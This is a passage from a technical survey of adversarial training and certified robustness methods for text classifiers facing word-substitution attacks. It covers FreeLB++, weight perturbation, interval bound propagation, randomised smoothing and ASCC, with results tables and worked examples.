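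The extra passes can be hard to justify if accuracy is the only aim. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system for a logical reasoning competition. The system scored 57.53 with FreeLB and the same with a less compute-intensive penalty for inconsistent predictions. The team dropped FreeLB when it moved to a larger model.

### Larger perturbations give more robustness

The geometry suggests that training in a ball should be a poor defence against synonyms, and some results support this. Dong and colleagues found that it raised a recurrent network's accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack only from 1.0% to 20.1%. But Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, obtained much better results with BERT by using larger perturbations.

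They compared eleven existing and new defences under the same attacks, on 1,000 test examples from each dataset. The attacks were TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, which can misspell words as well as replace them. Each attack had to observe four limits:

- It could change at most 30% of the words in an AG News article or 10% in an IMDB review.
- It could consider at most 50 substitutes per word.
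- The altered text had to have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, according to a sentence encoder.
- It could query the model at most 50 times per word of the text.

Li and colleagues first varied FreeLB's norm limit on AG News. Accuracy under TextFooler was 30.5% with a limit of 0.01, 36.1% with 0.1 and 45.8% with 1. Removing the limit gave the same result as a limit of 1, because the perturbation could not reach a length of 1. After $t$ steps of length $\alpha$, the perturbation can be at most $t\alpha$ longer than it was at the start, so without a limit the number of steps determines how far the search can go.

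FreeLB++, a variant of FreeLB, removes the norm limit on perturbations and takes more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. On AG News, clean accuracy peaked at five steps, while robustness improved up to 30 steps and then declined.

Three of the other defences need a list of synonyms. ASCC and DNE train on mixtures of the embeddings of a word and its synonyms, and SAFER averages the model's predictions over many random substitutions. In the main comparison, their lists came from ordinary embeddings and the attackers' from counter-fitted ones. Li and colleagues then repeated the test on AG News with these defences using the attacker's own list:

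| Defence | Unmodified text | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| PGD on embeddings | 94.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% |
| ASCC, different list | 92.3% | 28.2% | 37.0% |
| ASCC, attacker's list | 91.4% | 39.0% | 44.2% |
| DNE, different list | 93.9% | 28.7% | 28.2% |
| DNE, attacker's list | 93.4% | 44.9% | 42.2% |
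| SAFER, different list | 94.3% | 31.8% | 41.2% |
| SAFER, attacker's list | 93.8% | 46.6% | 55.4% |

Giving defenses the attacker's substitution list raised their accuracy under TextFooler by 11 to 16 points, but FreeLB++ was still more accurate without any list. Under TextBugger, it beat SAFER by only half a point. On IMDB, FreeLB++ raised accuracy under TextFooler from 10.3% to 45.3%, compared with 29.4% for FreeLB and 39.5% for SAFER with a list different from the attacker's.

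FreeLB++ did not always improve on FreeLB. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, it scored 41.8%, while FreeLB scored 43.9%. The comparison may also be unfair to FreeLB. Li and colleagues gave 0.01 as its usual norm limit, but Zhu and colleagues used that value for only one GLUE task and much larger values for the rest.

Even so, these results show that training on a badly shaped region can be useful. Although a ball doesn't fit any particular list of synonyms, using one means the defender doesn't have to guess which list the attacker will use. Li and colleagues suggested that more steps help by exposing the model to more of the embedding space, until the perturbed examples become too unlike real text.

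Later tests with smaller perturbations had weaker results. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, trained BERT with PGD on short film reviews, and its accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 6.6% to 8.7%. They set the norm limit to 1 but took five steps with a step size of 0.03, starting from a perturbation of about 0.05. If each step has a fixed length, as in FreeLB, the perturbation could not exceed about 0.2, so the limit would have had no effect. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) uses FreeLB as a baseline with three steps and limits of 0.15 to 0.6. Such settings come from work on ordinary accuracy, and tests that use them may understate how well the method can defend a model.

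### Perturbing the parameters as well

Unlike words, a model's parameters really are continuous, so moving them slightly always gives another valid model. Adversarial weight perturbation, which researchers first developed for images, looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss. If $x'$ is an adversarial input and $v$ a change to the parameters, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert v\rVert_2\le\rho}L(\theta+v,x',y)\Big].$$

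The usual approximation for $v$ is again one step along the gradient, this time with respect to $\theta$.

In *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) combined weight perturbation with FreeLB. At each step, their method, MAWP, moves both the parameters and the embeddings in the direction that raises the loss. It averages the gradients from these steps and applies the average to the original parameters. It also adds up the parameter changes that raised the loss and moves the parameters in the opposite direction, carrying some of this movement over from one batch to the next.

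Xu and colleagues tested BERT against TextFooler both with limits like those of Li and colleagues and without them. All the adversarial methods took ten steps:

| Training | SST-2, limited | SST-2, unlimited | IMDB, limited | IMDB, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.9% | 11.8% | 26.9% | 8.5% |
| FreeLB++ | 33.8% | 13.3% | 48.2% | 15.8% |
| FreeLB with standard weight perturbation | 35.4% | 14.8% | 49.2% | 18.8% |
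| MAWP | 41.5% | 31.3% | 58.4% | 36.0% |

Without the limits, FreeLB++'s advantage over ordinary training shrank from 13.9 points to 1.6 on SST-2 and from 21.3 to 7.3 on IMDB. Some of the additional successful attacks probably changed the meaning of the text. But the limits also cap the number of queries, so part of the advantage may have come from stopping the attacker early.

Standard weight perturbation added only one to three points to FreeLB++. MAWP added much more, which suggests that its extra movement of the parameters matters more than the search for a worst-case change to them. On AG News, however, MAWP did slightly worse than standard weight perturbation under the limited attack, with 50.7% against 51.6%. MAWP also makes training slower because it computes a new change to the parameters at every step.

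## Can the worst-case loss be bounded from above?

Neither an attack nor a perturbed embedding can prove that a model is right on every sentence in the attack set. Certified training gives such a proof for some texts. It minimises a number $U(\theta,x,y)$ that is provably at least as high as the worst-case loss:

$$\max_{\hat{x}\in A(x)} L(\theta,\hat{x},y)\;\le\;U(\theta,x,y).$$

If $U$ is below $\ln 2$, the model is proven to give the correct label to every sentence in $A(x)$. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts for which $U$ is below $\ln 2$, so it can't exceed robust accuracy. If $U$ is above $\ln 2$, the model may still be robust on that text, because $U$ may overestimate the worst-case loss.

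In 2019, Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both computed $U$ with interval bound propagation (IBP), which several of Huang's co-authors had helped develop, originally for images. IBP computes a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, from the input to the loss.

### Drawing a box around the substitutes

Jia and colleagues start from the embeddings of the permitted words. Write $e_{w,j}$ for the $j$-th number in the embedding of word $w$. At position $i$, the limits for that number are

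$$\ell_{ij}=\min_{w\in S(x,i)} e_{w,j},\qquad u_{ij}=\max_{w\in S(x,i)} e_{w,j}.$$

Together, the limits describe the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains every permitted word. In the earlier example, "terrible" is at $(-2, 1)$, "horrific" at $(-1, 2)$ and "dreadful" at $(-2.5, 0)$, so the box runs from $-2.5$ to $-1$ in the first direction and from 0 to 2 in the second. The box excludes "wonderful" at $(-3.2, 1)$, whereas any ball centered on "terrible" that contains "horrific" also contains "wonderful". But the box still contains many points that are not words, such as the corner $(-1, 0)$.

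Replacing the finite attack set with a larger continuous region is called a relaxation. One box per position covers every combination of substitutes, so the number of boxes never exceeds the number of words, even for a review with $10^{31}$ versions.

### Carrying the limits through the network

Each operation in the network needs a rule that turns limits on its inputs into limits on its output.

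An affine step computes $z=a^\top v+b$, a weighted sum plus a constant. It is largest when every positive weight multiplies an upper limit and every negative weight multiplies a lower one. The output therefore lies between $\mu-r$ and $\mu+r$, where

$$\mu=\tfrac12 a^\top(\ell+u)+b,\qquad r=\tfrac12|a|^\top(u-\ell).$$

ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so IBP applies it to both limits. The same goes for the sigmoid and tanh functions.

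When two numbers each lie within a known range, their smallest and largest possible products are among the four products of the ranges' endpoints. If one number lies between $-1$ and 2 and the other between 3 and 4, the four products are $-3$, $-4$, 6 and 8, so the product lies between $-4$ and 8. Jia and colleagues needed this rule for the LSTM, a recurrent network that controls its memory by multiplying numbers, and for attention, which scores pairs of words by summing products.

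The weight that softmax gives to item $c$ is largest when its own score is at the upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits:

$$\frac{e^{u_c}}{e^{u_c}+\sum_{j\neq c}e^{\ell_j}}.$$

The loss is highest when the correct label's logit is at its lower limit and the other logits are at their upper limits.

Suppose a negative review consists only of the word "terrible". A small network computes $h=\max(0,\,v_2-v_1)$ from the word's embedding, and the logit for "negative" is $z=h-0.5$, with the other logit fixed at 0. Over the box, $v_2-v_1$ ranges from 1 to 4.5, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged and $z$ ranges from 0.5 to 4. The loss is then at most $\ln(1+e^{-0.5})\approx 0.47$. This is below $\ln 2$, so the network provably gives the right label for all three words. The true worst case is "dreadful", with a loss of only 0.13.

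Changing the constant from $-0.5$ to $-1.5$ reduces the lower limit on $z$ to $-0.5$ and raises the bound on the loss to 0.97, so the proof fails. The network still labels all three words correctly, with a worst-case loss of 0.31.

### Where the slack comes from

If two substitutes have embeddings $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and a network scores a word by $v_1-v_2$, both words score 0. The box around them also contains $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which score 1 and $-1$, so IBP gives a range from $-1$ to 1. Its limits on each coordinate are correct, but it doesn't account for the two coordinates always rising together. If the network adds up the scores of 33 such words, the range grows to between $-33$ and 33, although every sentence built from these substitutes scores 0. The convex hull of the two embeddings, the line segment between them, would give the exact value of 0.

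IBP loses information in the same way at every later layer, because it draws a new box around each layer's outputs. For example, if two attention scores each lie between 0 and 1, either weight can be as high as 0.73 after the softmax. IBP then allows both weights to be that high at once, for a total of 1.46, even though they must sum to 1.

### Training on the bound

Jia and colleagues trained on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the bound:

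$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)}(1-\kappa)\,L(\theta,x,y)+\kappa\,U(\theta,x,y),$$

with $\kappa=0.8$ on IMDB and 0.5 on SNLI. The rules for the limits are as easy to differentiate as the network itself, so gradient descent can lower $U$ directly, without running an attack. Training can lower $U$ by making the worst sentence less harmful, or by choosing parameters for which the limits have less slack.

Earlier work on images had found the objective easier to optimise if the permitted region starts small. Jia and colleagues therefore shrank each box towards the original word's embedding by a factor $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon=0$ leaves only that embedding and $\epsilon=1$ gives the full box. They raised $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1 and $\kappa$ from 0 to its final value over 20 to 50 epochs, depending on the model and dataset, then continued training with both fixed.

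Using full boxes from the start reduced the convolutional network's certified accuracy on 1,000 development reviews from 72.5% to 67.6%. Growing the boxes gradually but keeping $\kappa$ constant raised it from 72.5% to 74.5%, so only the gradual growth of the boxes seems to have helped. For a simpler model that averages the word embeddings, using full boxes from the start reduced certified accuracy from 68.8% to 46.6%, but when $\kappa$ was also constant, it fell only to 66.3%.

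The choice of embeddings mattered even more. Jia and colleagues passed each pretrained embedding through a learned linear layer and a ReLU before drawing the box. Suppose this layer turns $(v_1,v_2)$ into $(v_1+v_2,\,v_1-v_2)$. The words at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ move to $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$, and the box around them shrinks to a line segment on which the second number is always 0, so the slack in the example disappears.

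The convolutional network reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy on the development set without the learned layer or with the box drawn before it, compared with about 50% for a classifier that always gives the same answer. After certified training, the layer shrank the boxes, relative to the spread of the vocabulary, for 78.2% of the words with neighbours, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training.

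### How much Jia and colleagues could certify

Jia and colleagues measured both accuracy under the genetic attack and certified accuracy, and each model's robust accuracy lies between the two:

| Dataset and model | Training | Genetic attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, convolutional | Random variants | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB, convolutional | Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |
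| IMDB, averaged embeddings | Certified | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| IMDB, LSTM | Certified | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| SNLI, summed embeddings | Ordinary | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI, summed embeddings | Random variants | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| SNLI, summed embeddings | Certified | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| SNLI, attention | Random variants | 70.8% | 1.4% |
| SNLI, attention | Certified | 73.7% | 72.4% |

The robust accuracy of the certified convolutional network on these 1,000 IMDB reviews is between 74.2% and 75.0%, a narrow range for attack sets of this size. For the network trained on random variants, it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. IBP gives almost no information about a network whose training did not keep the limits tight.

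On SNLI, certified training raised accuracy under attack by only 3 to 7 points over training on random variants, so its larger benefit there is the proven upper bound on the worst-case loss.

An epoch of certified training took two to four times as long as an ordinary one. Computing certificates for 1,000 test reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

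The certified network's remaining errors were also mostly on reviews where it had been less confident before the attack. It had given the correct label more than 70% probability on the original review in only 14% of these errors, compared with 92% for the ordinarily trained network. Certified training also nearly eliminated errors that required many substitutions, so when the attack succeeded, it had almost always changed only a couple of words.

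These gains came with a drop in clean accuracy, from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for the summed embeddings on SNLI. The certified IMDB network classified only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues pointed out that noise from invalid substitutions may not fully explain this, because a large enough network should be able to fit noisy training data. They thought that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help. An upper bound must cover every substituted sentence whose meaning has changed, including those an attack might miss, as well as every point in the boxes that is not a word.

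### A simplex for a limited number of changes

The boxes allow the attacker to change every word at once. If the attacker has a budget of $b$ changes, they include far too much. Huang and colleagues built a smaller region out of single substitutions. Let $s$ be the embeddings of the original text, joined into one vector, and let $p^{(m)}$ be the same vector after the $m$-th possible single swap. Their region is the convex hull of $s$ and the points

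$$s+b\,\big(p^{(m)}-s\big).$$

They call it a simplex, the general name for shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra. It contains every text with exactly $b$ swaps, because such a text is the average of the $b$ corresponding corners:

$$s+\sum_{k=1}^{b}\big(p^{(m_k)}-s\big)=\frac1b\sum_{k=1}^{b}\Big[s+b\,\big(p^{(m_k)}-s\big)\Big].$$

If the attacker makes fewer swaps, the unused weight goes to $s$.

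Suppose a text has three words, each embedded as the number 0 with a substitute embedded as 1, and the attacker may change two of them. The corners of the simplex are $(0,0,0)$, $(2,0,0)$, $(0,2,0)$ and $(0,0,2)$. The simplex contains the sentence $(1,1,0)$, which lies halfway between two corners, but not $(1,1,1)$, which would take three changes. A unit that adds the three numbers can reach at most 2 in the simplex and 3 in the box. With 33 words and still two changes, the limits would be 2 and 33.

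Scaling up loosens the bounds. The point $(2,0,0)$ moves one word twice the distance to its substitute, so a unit that depends only on that word gets an upper limit of 2 instead of 1. A box around the simplex at the input would be looser still, because it would let all three numbers reach 2 at once. Huang and colleagues therefore compute limits only after the first layer. An affine function on the simplex reaches its highest and lowest values at corners, and a function such as ReLU preserves the order, so they run the first layer on each corner and record the lowest and highest value of each unit. They use ordinary IBP from the second layer on.

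In training, they gradually raised the weight on the bound from 0 to 0.75. They then tested the networks on every sentence in the attack set, so the last column gives the exact robust accuracy:

| Changes allowed | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, certified training | HotFlip, certified training | Robust accuracy, certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3 typos | 79.8% | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
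| SST, 3 synonyms | 84.8% | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| AG News, 2 typos | 89.5% | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

In the exhaustive test of typos on SST, adversarial training with HotFlip reached 25.8% accuracy, and certified training scored 47.3 points higher. The advantage was 5.5 points on AG News and 1.9 points for synonyms. In the synonym experiment, certified training also had 3.3 points lower clean accuracy than adversarial training, so the case for it is weak when sentences are short and have few synonyms.

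The distance between synonyms also affects the bound. When Huang and colleagues used counter-fitted embeddings as the classifier's input, the simplex became smaller and IBP could certify up to 33.2% more examples, but clean accuracy fell slightly.

### Why the limits widen in deep networks

All these networks were shallow. In an affine layer, the width of a unit's interval is the sum of the input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If the absolute weights sum to 2 at every unit, the intervals can double in width at each layer and be 4,096 times as wide after twelve layers.

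Real variation grows much more slowly because many effects cancel. Suppose a unit has 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or $-0.1$. The absolute weights sum to 10, so IBP makes the interval ten times as wide. If the inputs vary independently, the output typically varies only about as much as one input, since $0.1\sqrt{100}=1$. ReLU never widens an interval, but it doesn't correct for the cancellation that IBP ignores.

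An LSTM is deep in a different way, because it repeats its calculation for each word. Jia and colleagues suggested that this explains its lower results on IMDB. However, a long chain of calculations does not always prevent high certified accuracy. They trained an LSTM to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while the attacker could replace every word in between with any other. It reached 100% certified accuracy, although the training sequences had at most ten words.

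The problem is much worse for BERT. In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) tried interval bound propagation (IBP) on it and obtained no usable bound, which they attributed to intervals that grow exponentially with depth.

### Linear bounds

Limits that depend on the input can preserve some of the cancellation. Linear bounds give each unit a lower and an upper limit that are linear functions of the embeddings instead of constants. Affine steps then need no approximation. For a ReLU whose input $h$ can lie anywhere between a negative $\ell$ and a positive $u$, suitable limits are

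$$\alpha h\;\le\;\max(0,h)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(h-\ell)}{u-\ell},$$

where $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1.

Suppose two units both compute $\max(0,v)$ for the same $v$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but IBP gives a range from $-1$ to $1$. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the linear limits give at most $\tfrac12(v+1)-\tfrac12 v=\tfrac12$ and, by symmetry, at least $-\tfrac12$, so the range is half as wide.

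A linear function of the embeddings is also easy to maximise over real sentences. At each position, one picks the substitute that raises the function most and, if only $b$ changes are allowed, keeps only the $b$ largest increases. For the words at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the maximum is exactly 0.

In 2020, Kaidi Xu and others released auto_LiRPA, a software library that derives such bounds automatically for many kinds of network, including transformers, the family BERT belongs to. Linear bounds take more computation than IBP, and the approximation errors at ReLU, product and softmax steps still accumulate with depth.

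### Certifying a vote

Randomised smoothing runs the network on many random variants of the input, takes a vote, and then proves that no permitted attack can change its result. This avoids propagating bounds through a large network.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, draw the variants by replacing each word with a random member of a larger set of related words, its perturbation set. Let $g(x,c)$ be the probability that the network gives label $c$ to a random variant of $x$. If an attacker replaces a word with a synonym, the synonym has its own perturbation set, which partly overlaps the original one. Write $o_i$ for the smallest overlap, as a share of the set, that any permitted synonym at position $i$ can leave. Then, for any text $\hat{x}$ in the attack set,

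$$|g(\hat{x},c)-g(x,c)|\;\le\;1-\prod_i o_i .$$

The product is the smallest possible share of variants of $x$ that SAFER could equally well have drawn for $\hat{x}$. Only the other variants can change the vote. If the correct label leads the runner-up by more than twice the right-hand side, no attack can change the predicted label.

Small gaps in the overlap add up quickly. If ten words each have an overlap of 98%, the attacker can shift a label's share by up to 18 points, so the correct label must lead by at least 37 points. With 35 such words, the required lead would exceed 100 points, making a certificate impossible.

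To get enough overlap, Ye and colleagues linked synonyms into chains and defined each word's perturbation set as the 100 most similar words reachable through them. If fewer than 100 are reachable, the set contains all of them, so every word in the group has the same set and swapping one for another doesn't affect the vote. This is similar to merging synonyms into one symbol, but the size limit keeps "good" and "terrible" from being merged too. With a limit of 100 words, a convolutional network had 88.1% clean accuracy and 81.2% certified accuracy on IMDB. Raising the limit to 1,000 reduced clean accuracy to 67.5%. Lowering it to 20 barely changed clean accuracy (88.5%) but reduced certified accuracy to 65.6%.

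SAFER needs only the network's predicted labels, so it works with any architecture. Ye and colleagues used it with BERT to reach a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB. Jia and colleagues' IBP method reached 79.74% with a convolutional network under the same substitutions. On Amazon reviews, which have five possible ratings, the convolutional version of SAFER reached only 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for IBP.

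The certificate applies only to the vote, so BERT may still mislabel an altered review when run once in the ordinary way. The certificate can also be wrong because it relies on sampling. Ye and colleagues used 5,000 variants per review and accepted a 1% chance of certifying a review that is not robust. With two labels, this adds about 5 percentage points to the lead the correct label needs. The proof also covers only the listed synonyms. In Li and colleagues' tests on AG News, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was about 15 points lower when its list differed from the attacker's.

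### Adding noise after a small encoder

Zhao and colleagues combined smoothing with IBP in a method called CISS. A shallow convolutional encoder turns the text into a vector, and IBP bounds how far substitutions can move it. CISS then adds Gaussian noise to the vector and passes the result through a small decoder to BERT, so IBP doesn't have to be applied to BERT's layers.

If $\ell_j$ and $u_j$ are the IBP limits on the $j$-th number $z_j$ in the encoder's output, an attacker can move the output by a distance of at most

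$$\hat{R}=\sqrt{\sum_j \max(u_j-z_j,\;z_j-\ell_j)^2}.$$

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ a lower confidence limit on the share of noisy copies that get the correct label. A known result about Gaussian smoothing guarantees that no movement up to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With $\sigma=1$ and $p=0.99$, $R$ is 2.33. CISS certifies the text if $p$ is above one half and $\hat{R}\le R$, and its training loss adds a penalty when $\hat{R}$ comes too close to $R$ or exceeds it.

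Zhao and colleagues compared three methods using Jia and colleagues' substitution lists, without the language-model filter and with no limit on the number of changes:

| Method | Main network | Certified, IMDB | Certified, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Convolutional | 68.60% | 83.81% |
| SAFER | BERT | 69.20% | 80.63% |
| CISS | BERT | 76.45% | 90.58% |

SAFER's certified accuracy was 18 points lower than the 87.35% that Ye and colleagues had reported for BERT on the same dataset. The most obvious difference between the experiments is the substitution list, so certified accuracies from different lists are hardly comparable. When both methods used the same list, SAFER with BERT was barely ahead of IBP with a much simpler network on IMDB, and behind it on Yelp.

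An attack based on ASCC reduced the accuracy of CISS on IMDB to 78.29%, less than two points above its certified accuracy. Zhao and colleagues motivate the method with a causal inference argument that the noise removes the influence of features such as writing style, but the certificate does not depend on that argument. Like SAFER's certificate, it applies to a vote. It holds with 99.9% confidence for each text and takes just over 30,000 noisy samples to compute.

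### Bounds on derivatives

Another approach limits how steeply the output can change. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, define a growth bound matrix, whose entry $M_{ij}$ is at least as large as the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$, in absolute value, everywhere in the permitted region. If an attacker changes the input by $\delta$, then

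$$|F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)|\;\le\;\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j| .$$

Training adds the sum of the matrix entries to the loss as a penalty. Training a bidirectional LSTM on IMDB with this penalty took 25 seconds per epoch, compared with almost five minutes for IBP.

For a single affine step, the growth bound is looser than IBP. In the example with words at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the derivatives of $v_1-v_2$ are 1 and $-1$. The growth bound uses their absolute values and allows the score to change by 2 in either direction, while IBP allows a change of 1.

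The convolutional network kept a clean accuracy of 90.2% on IMDB and scored 76.3% under PWWS, 76.6% under the genetic attack and 84.3% under particle swarm. IBP had a clean accuracy of 81.7% and scored about 76% under all three attacks. These are good results, but Bouri and Saoud describe the 84.3% as certified accuracy when it is accuracy under the particle swarm attack. If the substitutes used by PWWS and particle swarm are all permitted, the PWWS result already shows that the model is less robust than 84.3% suggests. Shrinking the matrix proves nothing about a particular review unless someone also checks that the largest possible change is too small to alter the review's predicted label.

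Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a penalty on second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slope changes. If $T_{ijk}$ bounds the second derivatives, their limit on the change in output $i$ is

$$\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|+\tfrac12\sum_{j,k}T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k| .$$

The first sum is already a valid upper bound, so adding a nonnegative penalty only loosens it, contrary to the paper's claim that the penalty gives tighter certified robustness. The penalty may still help in training by making the network smoother. For the bidirectional LSTM, the paper computes the second-derivative bounds only for the last step in each direction, which does not limit the effect of changing a word earlier in the text.

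They report 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" for a convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, 23.4 points above the growth bound matrix. This is again accuracy under the particle swarm attack, measured only on questions the network classified correctly before the attack. Since the network's clean accuracy was 63.3%, it classified about 57% of all questions correctly under attack. The 67.3% for the growth bound matrix is taken unchanged from the 2025 experiments, which used randomly chosen test questions, so the newer method probably did worse when both are measured over all questions.

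## How does the convex-hull relaxation in ASCC work?

The boxes used in interval bound propagation contain every permitted word, but also many points far from any of those words. Dong and colleagues wanted a smaller region that they could search using gradients. Their method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), replaces each word with a weighted average of the embeddings in its substitution set and searches for the weights that most disturb the model. ASCC proves nothing about the trained model, but it needs only gradients and doesn't have to propagate bounds through the network's layers.

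### Choosing the region

Dong and colleagues set three requirements for the region. It should contain the embedding of every permitted substitute, because training would otherwise miss some of the attacker's options. It should contain as little else as possible, because needlessly difficult perturbations keep the model from learning useful information. It should also be continuous and convex, so that a gradient search can move through it. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

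The smallest region that meets the first and third requirements is the convex hull of the substitutes. In the earlier example, "terrible" is at $(-2, 1)$, "horrific" at $(-1, 2)$ and "dreadful" at $(-2.5, 0)$, so the hull is a triangle with an area of 0.25. The box around the same words has an area of 3, and the ball around "terrible" that just reaches "horrific" has an area of 6.3. The triangle also leaves out "wonderful" at $(-3.2, 1)$.

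The difference in size is more extreme with real embeddings, which have many more dimensions. A word and its eight substitutes are nine points, which span at most eight dimensions. In a 300-dimensional embedding space, their hull therefore has no volume, while the box usually extends in all 300 dimensions.

Each position in a text has its own hull, and the search can choose a point in each hull independently. Together, the hulls form the smallest convex region that contains every sentence in the attack set. For 33 words with eight substitutes each, 297 weights can describe any point in a region that contains more than $10^{31}$ sentences.

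### Searching over weights

Write $e_{ij}$ for the embedding of the $j$-th word in the substitution set at position $i$. Every point in the hull is a weighted average

$$\hat v_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,e_{ij},\qquad w_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j w_{ij}=1,$$

and every such average lies in the hull. Weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on "terrible", "horrific" and "dreadful" give the point $(-1.65, 1.2)$, which is not a word. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 give "horrific".

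Dong and colleagues rejected projected gradient descent because its projection step requires the corners of the hull, which would have to be recalculated whenever training changes the embeddings. They searched over the weights instead, and used a softmax to remove the constraints on them:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\hat w_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(\hat w_{ik})}.$$

The new variables $\hat w_{ij}$ can be any real numbers, and a softmax turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. The search therefore stays inside the hull without projection. It can get arbitrarily close to a single word but never reach it exactly, because softmax weights are never exactly zero.

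The chain rule shows how the search moves. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the mixture $\hat v_i$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat w_{ij}}=w_{ij}\;g_i^\top\big(e_{ij}-\hat v_i\big).$$

Apart from the factor $w_{ij}$, this is HotFlip's estimate of how much the loss would rise if word $j$ replaced the current mixture. HotFlip uses the estimate to replace a word outright, while ASCC can shift some of the weight, recompute the gradient and shift it again, at every position at once.

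Suppose the three words have equal weights, so the mixture is at $(-1.83, 1)$, and the gradient is again $(0.3, -0.1)$. The estimates are $-0.05$ for "terrible", $0.15$ for "horrific" and $-0.10$ for "dreadful", so the search moves weight to "horrific". Because of the factor $w_{ij}$, a word's gradient is close to zero once its weight is, and the search may then fail to bring the word back even if it would now do the most damage.

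### Pushing the mixture towards a real word

A search for high loss may well end on a mixture, which no attacker can type. Dong and colleagues discourage this with a penalty on the entropy of the weights,

$$H(w_i)=-\sum_j w_{ij}\ln w_{ij}.$$

Entropy is zero when one word has all the weight and highest when all the words have equal weight. The maximum is 0.69 for two words and 2.20 for nine. For a text of $n$ words, the attack becomes

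$$\max_{\hat w}\; L(\theta,\hat v,y)-\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(w_i),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the "sparse" part of the method's name. Counting the words with non-zero weight would be a more direct measure of sparsity, but the count gives the search no gradient to follow.

As a side effect, the entropy penalty makes every sentence in the attack set a local maximum of the penalised objective, for any positive $\alpha$. This happens because the slope of the entropy becomes infinitely steep as a word's weight approaches zero, so moving a tiny amount of weight away from a real word always increases the penalty by more than it can increase the loss. The search tends to end at a mixture of words when the penalty is weak, but a stronger penalty draws it to these maxima from further away, so it may settle on whichever words it approaches first.

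Changing the strength of the penalty during the search can ease this trade-off. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) does this in attacks on process reward models, which score the steps of a chain of reasoning. To raise the reward, the attack adds tokens (words or pieces of words) that each start as a mixture of the whole vocabulary, and it adjusts the penalty to force each mixture gradually towards a single token. Fifty added tokens raised one model's reward from 0.287 to 0.352, but a hundred lowered another's from 0.658 to 0.437.

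### The training objective

For training, Dong and colleagues combined the search with the ordinary loss on the original text. Let $\phi$ be the word embeddings, which are also trained, and $\theta$ the other parameters. Write $p(\cdot\,|\,v(x))$ for the label probabilities on the original text and $p(\cdot\,|\,\hat v)$ for those on the mixture. The complete objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\hat w}\Big\{-\ln p(y\,|\,v(x))-\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(w_i)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,v(x))\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\,|\,\hat v)\big)\Big\}\Big],$$

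with $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=4$. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the model gives label $c$ probability $p_c$ on the original and $q_c$ on the mixture, the divergence is $\sum_c p_c\ln(p_c/q_c)$. It is zero when the two predictions are identical.

The correct label $y$ appears only in the first term, which doesn't depend on $\hat w$. The inner maximisation therefore searches for the mixture that changes the prediction most, whether or not that makes the prediction worse. If the model is almost certain of the correct label on the original text, the divergence nearly equals the cross-entropy loss on the mixture, so it makes little difference which of the two is maximised, but it can matter when the model is less certain.

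Alzantot and colleagues' classifier labelled one review correctly with 78% confidence. Reducing this to 40.2% flips the answer and gives a divergence of 0.30. Raising it to 99% keeps the answer correct but gives a divergence of 0.49, so the search would select this harmless change instead. Training then teaches the model to give the same prediction throughout the hull and relies on the first term to make that prediction correct.

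For each batch of examples, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It looks up the embeddings of all the permitted words and sets up the variables $\hat w$.
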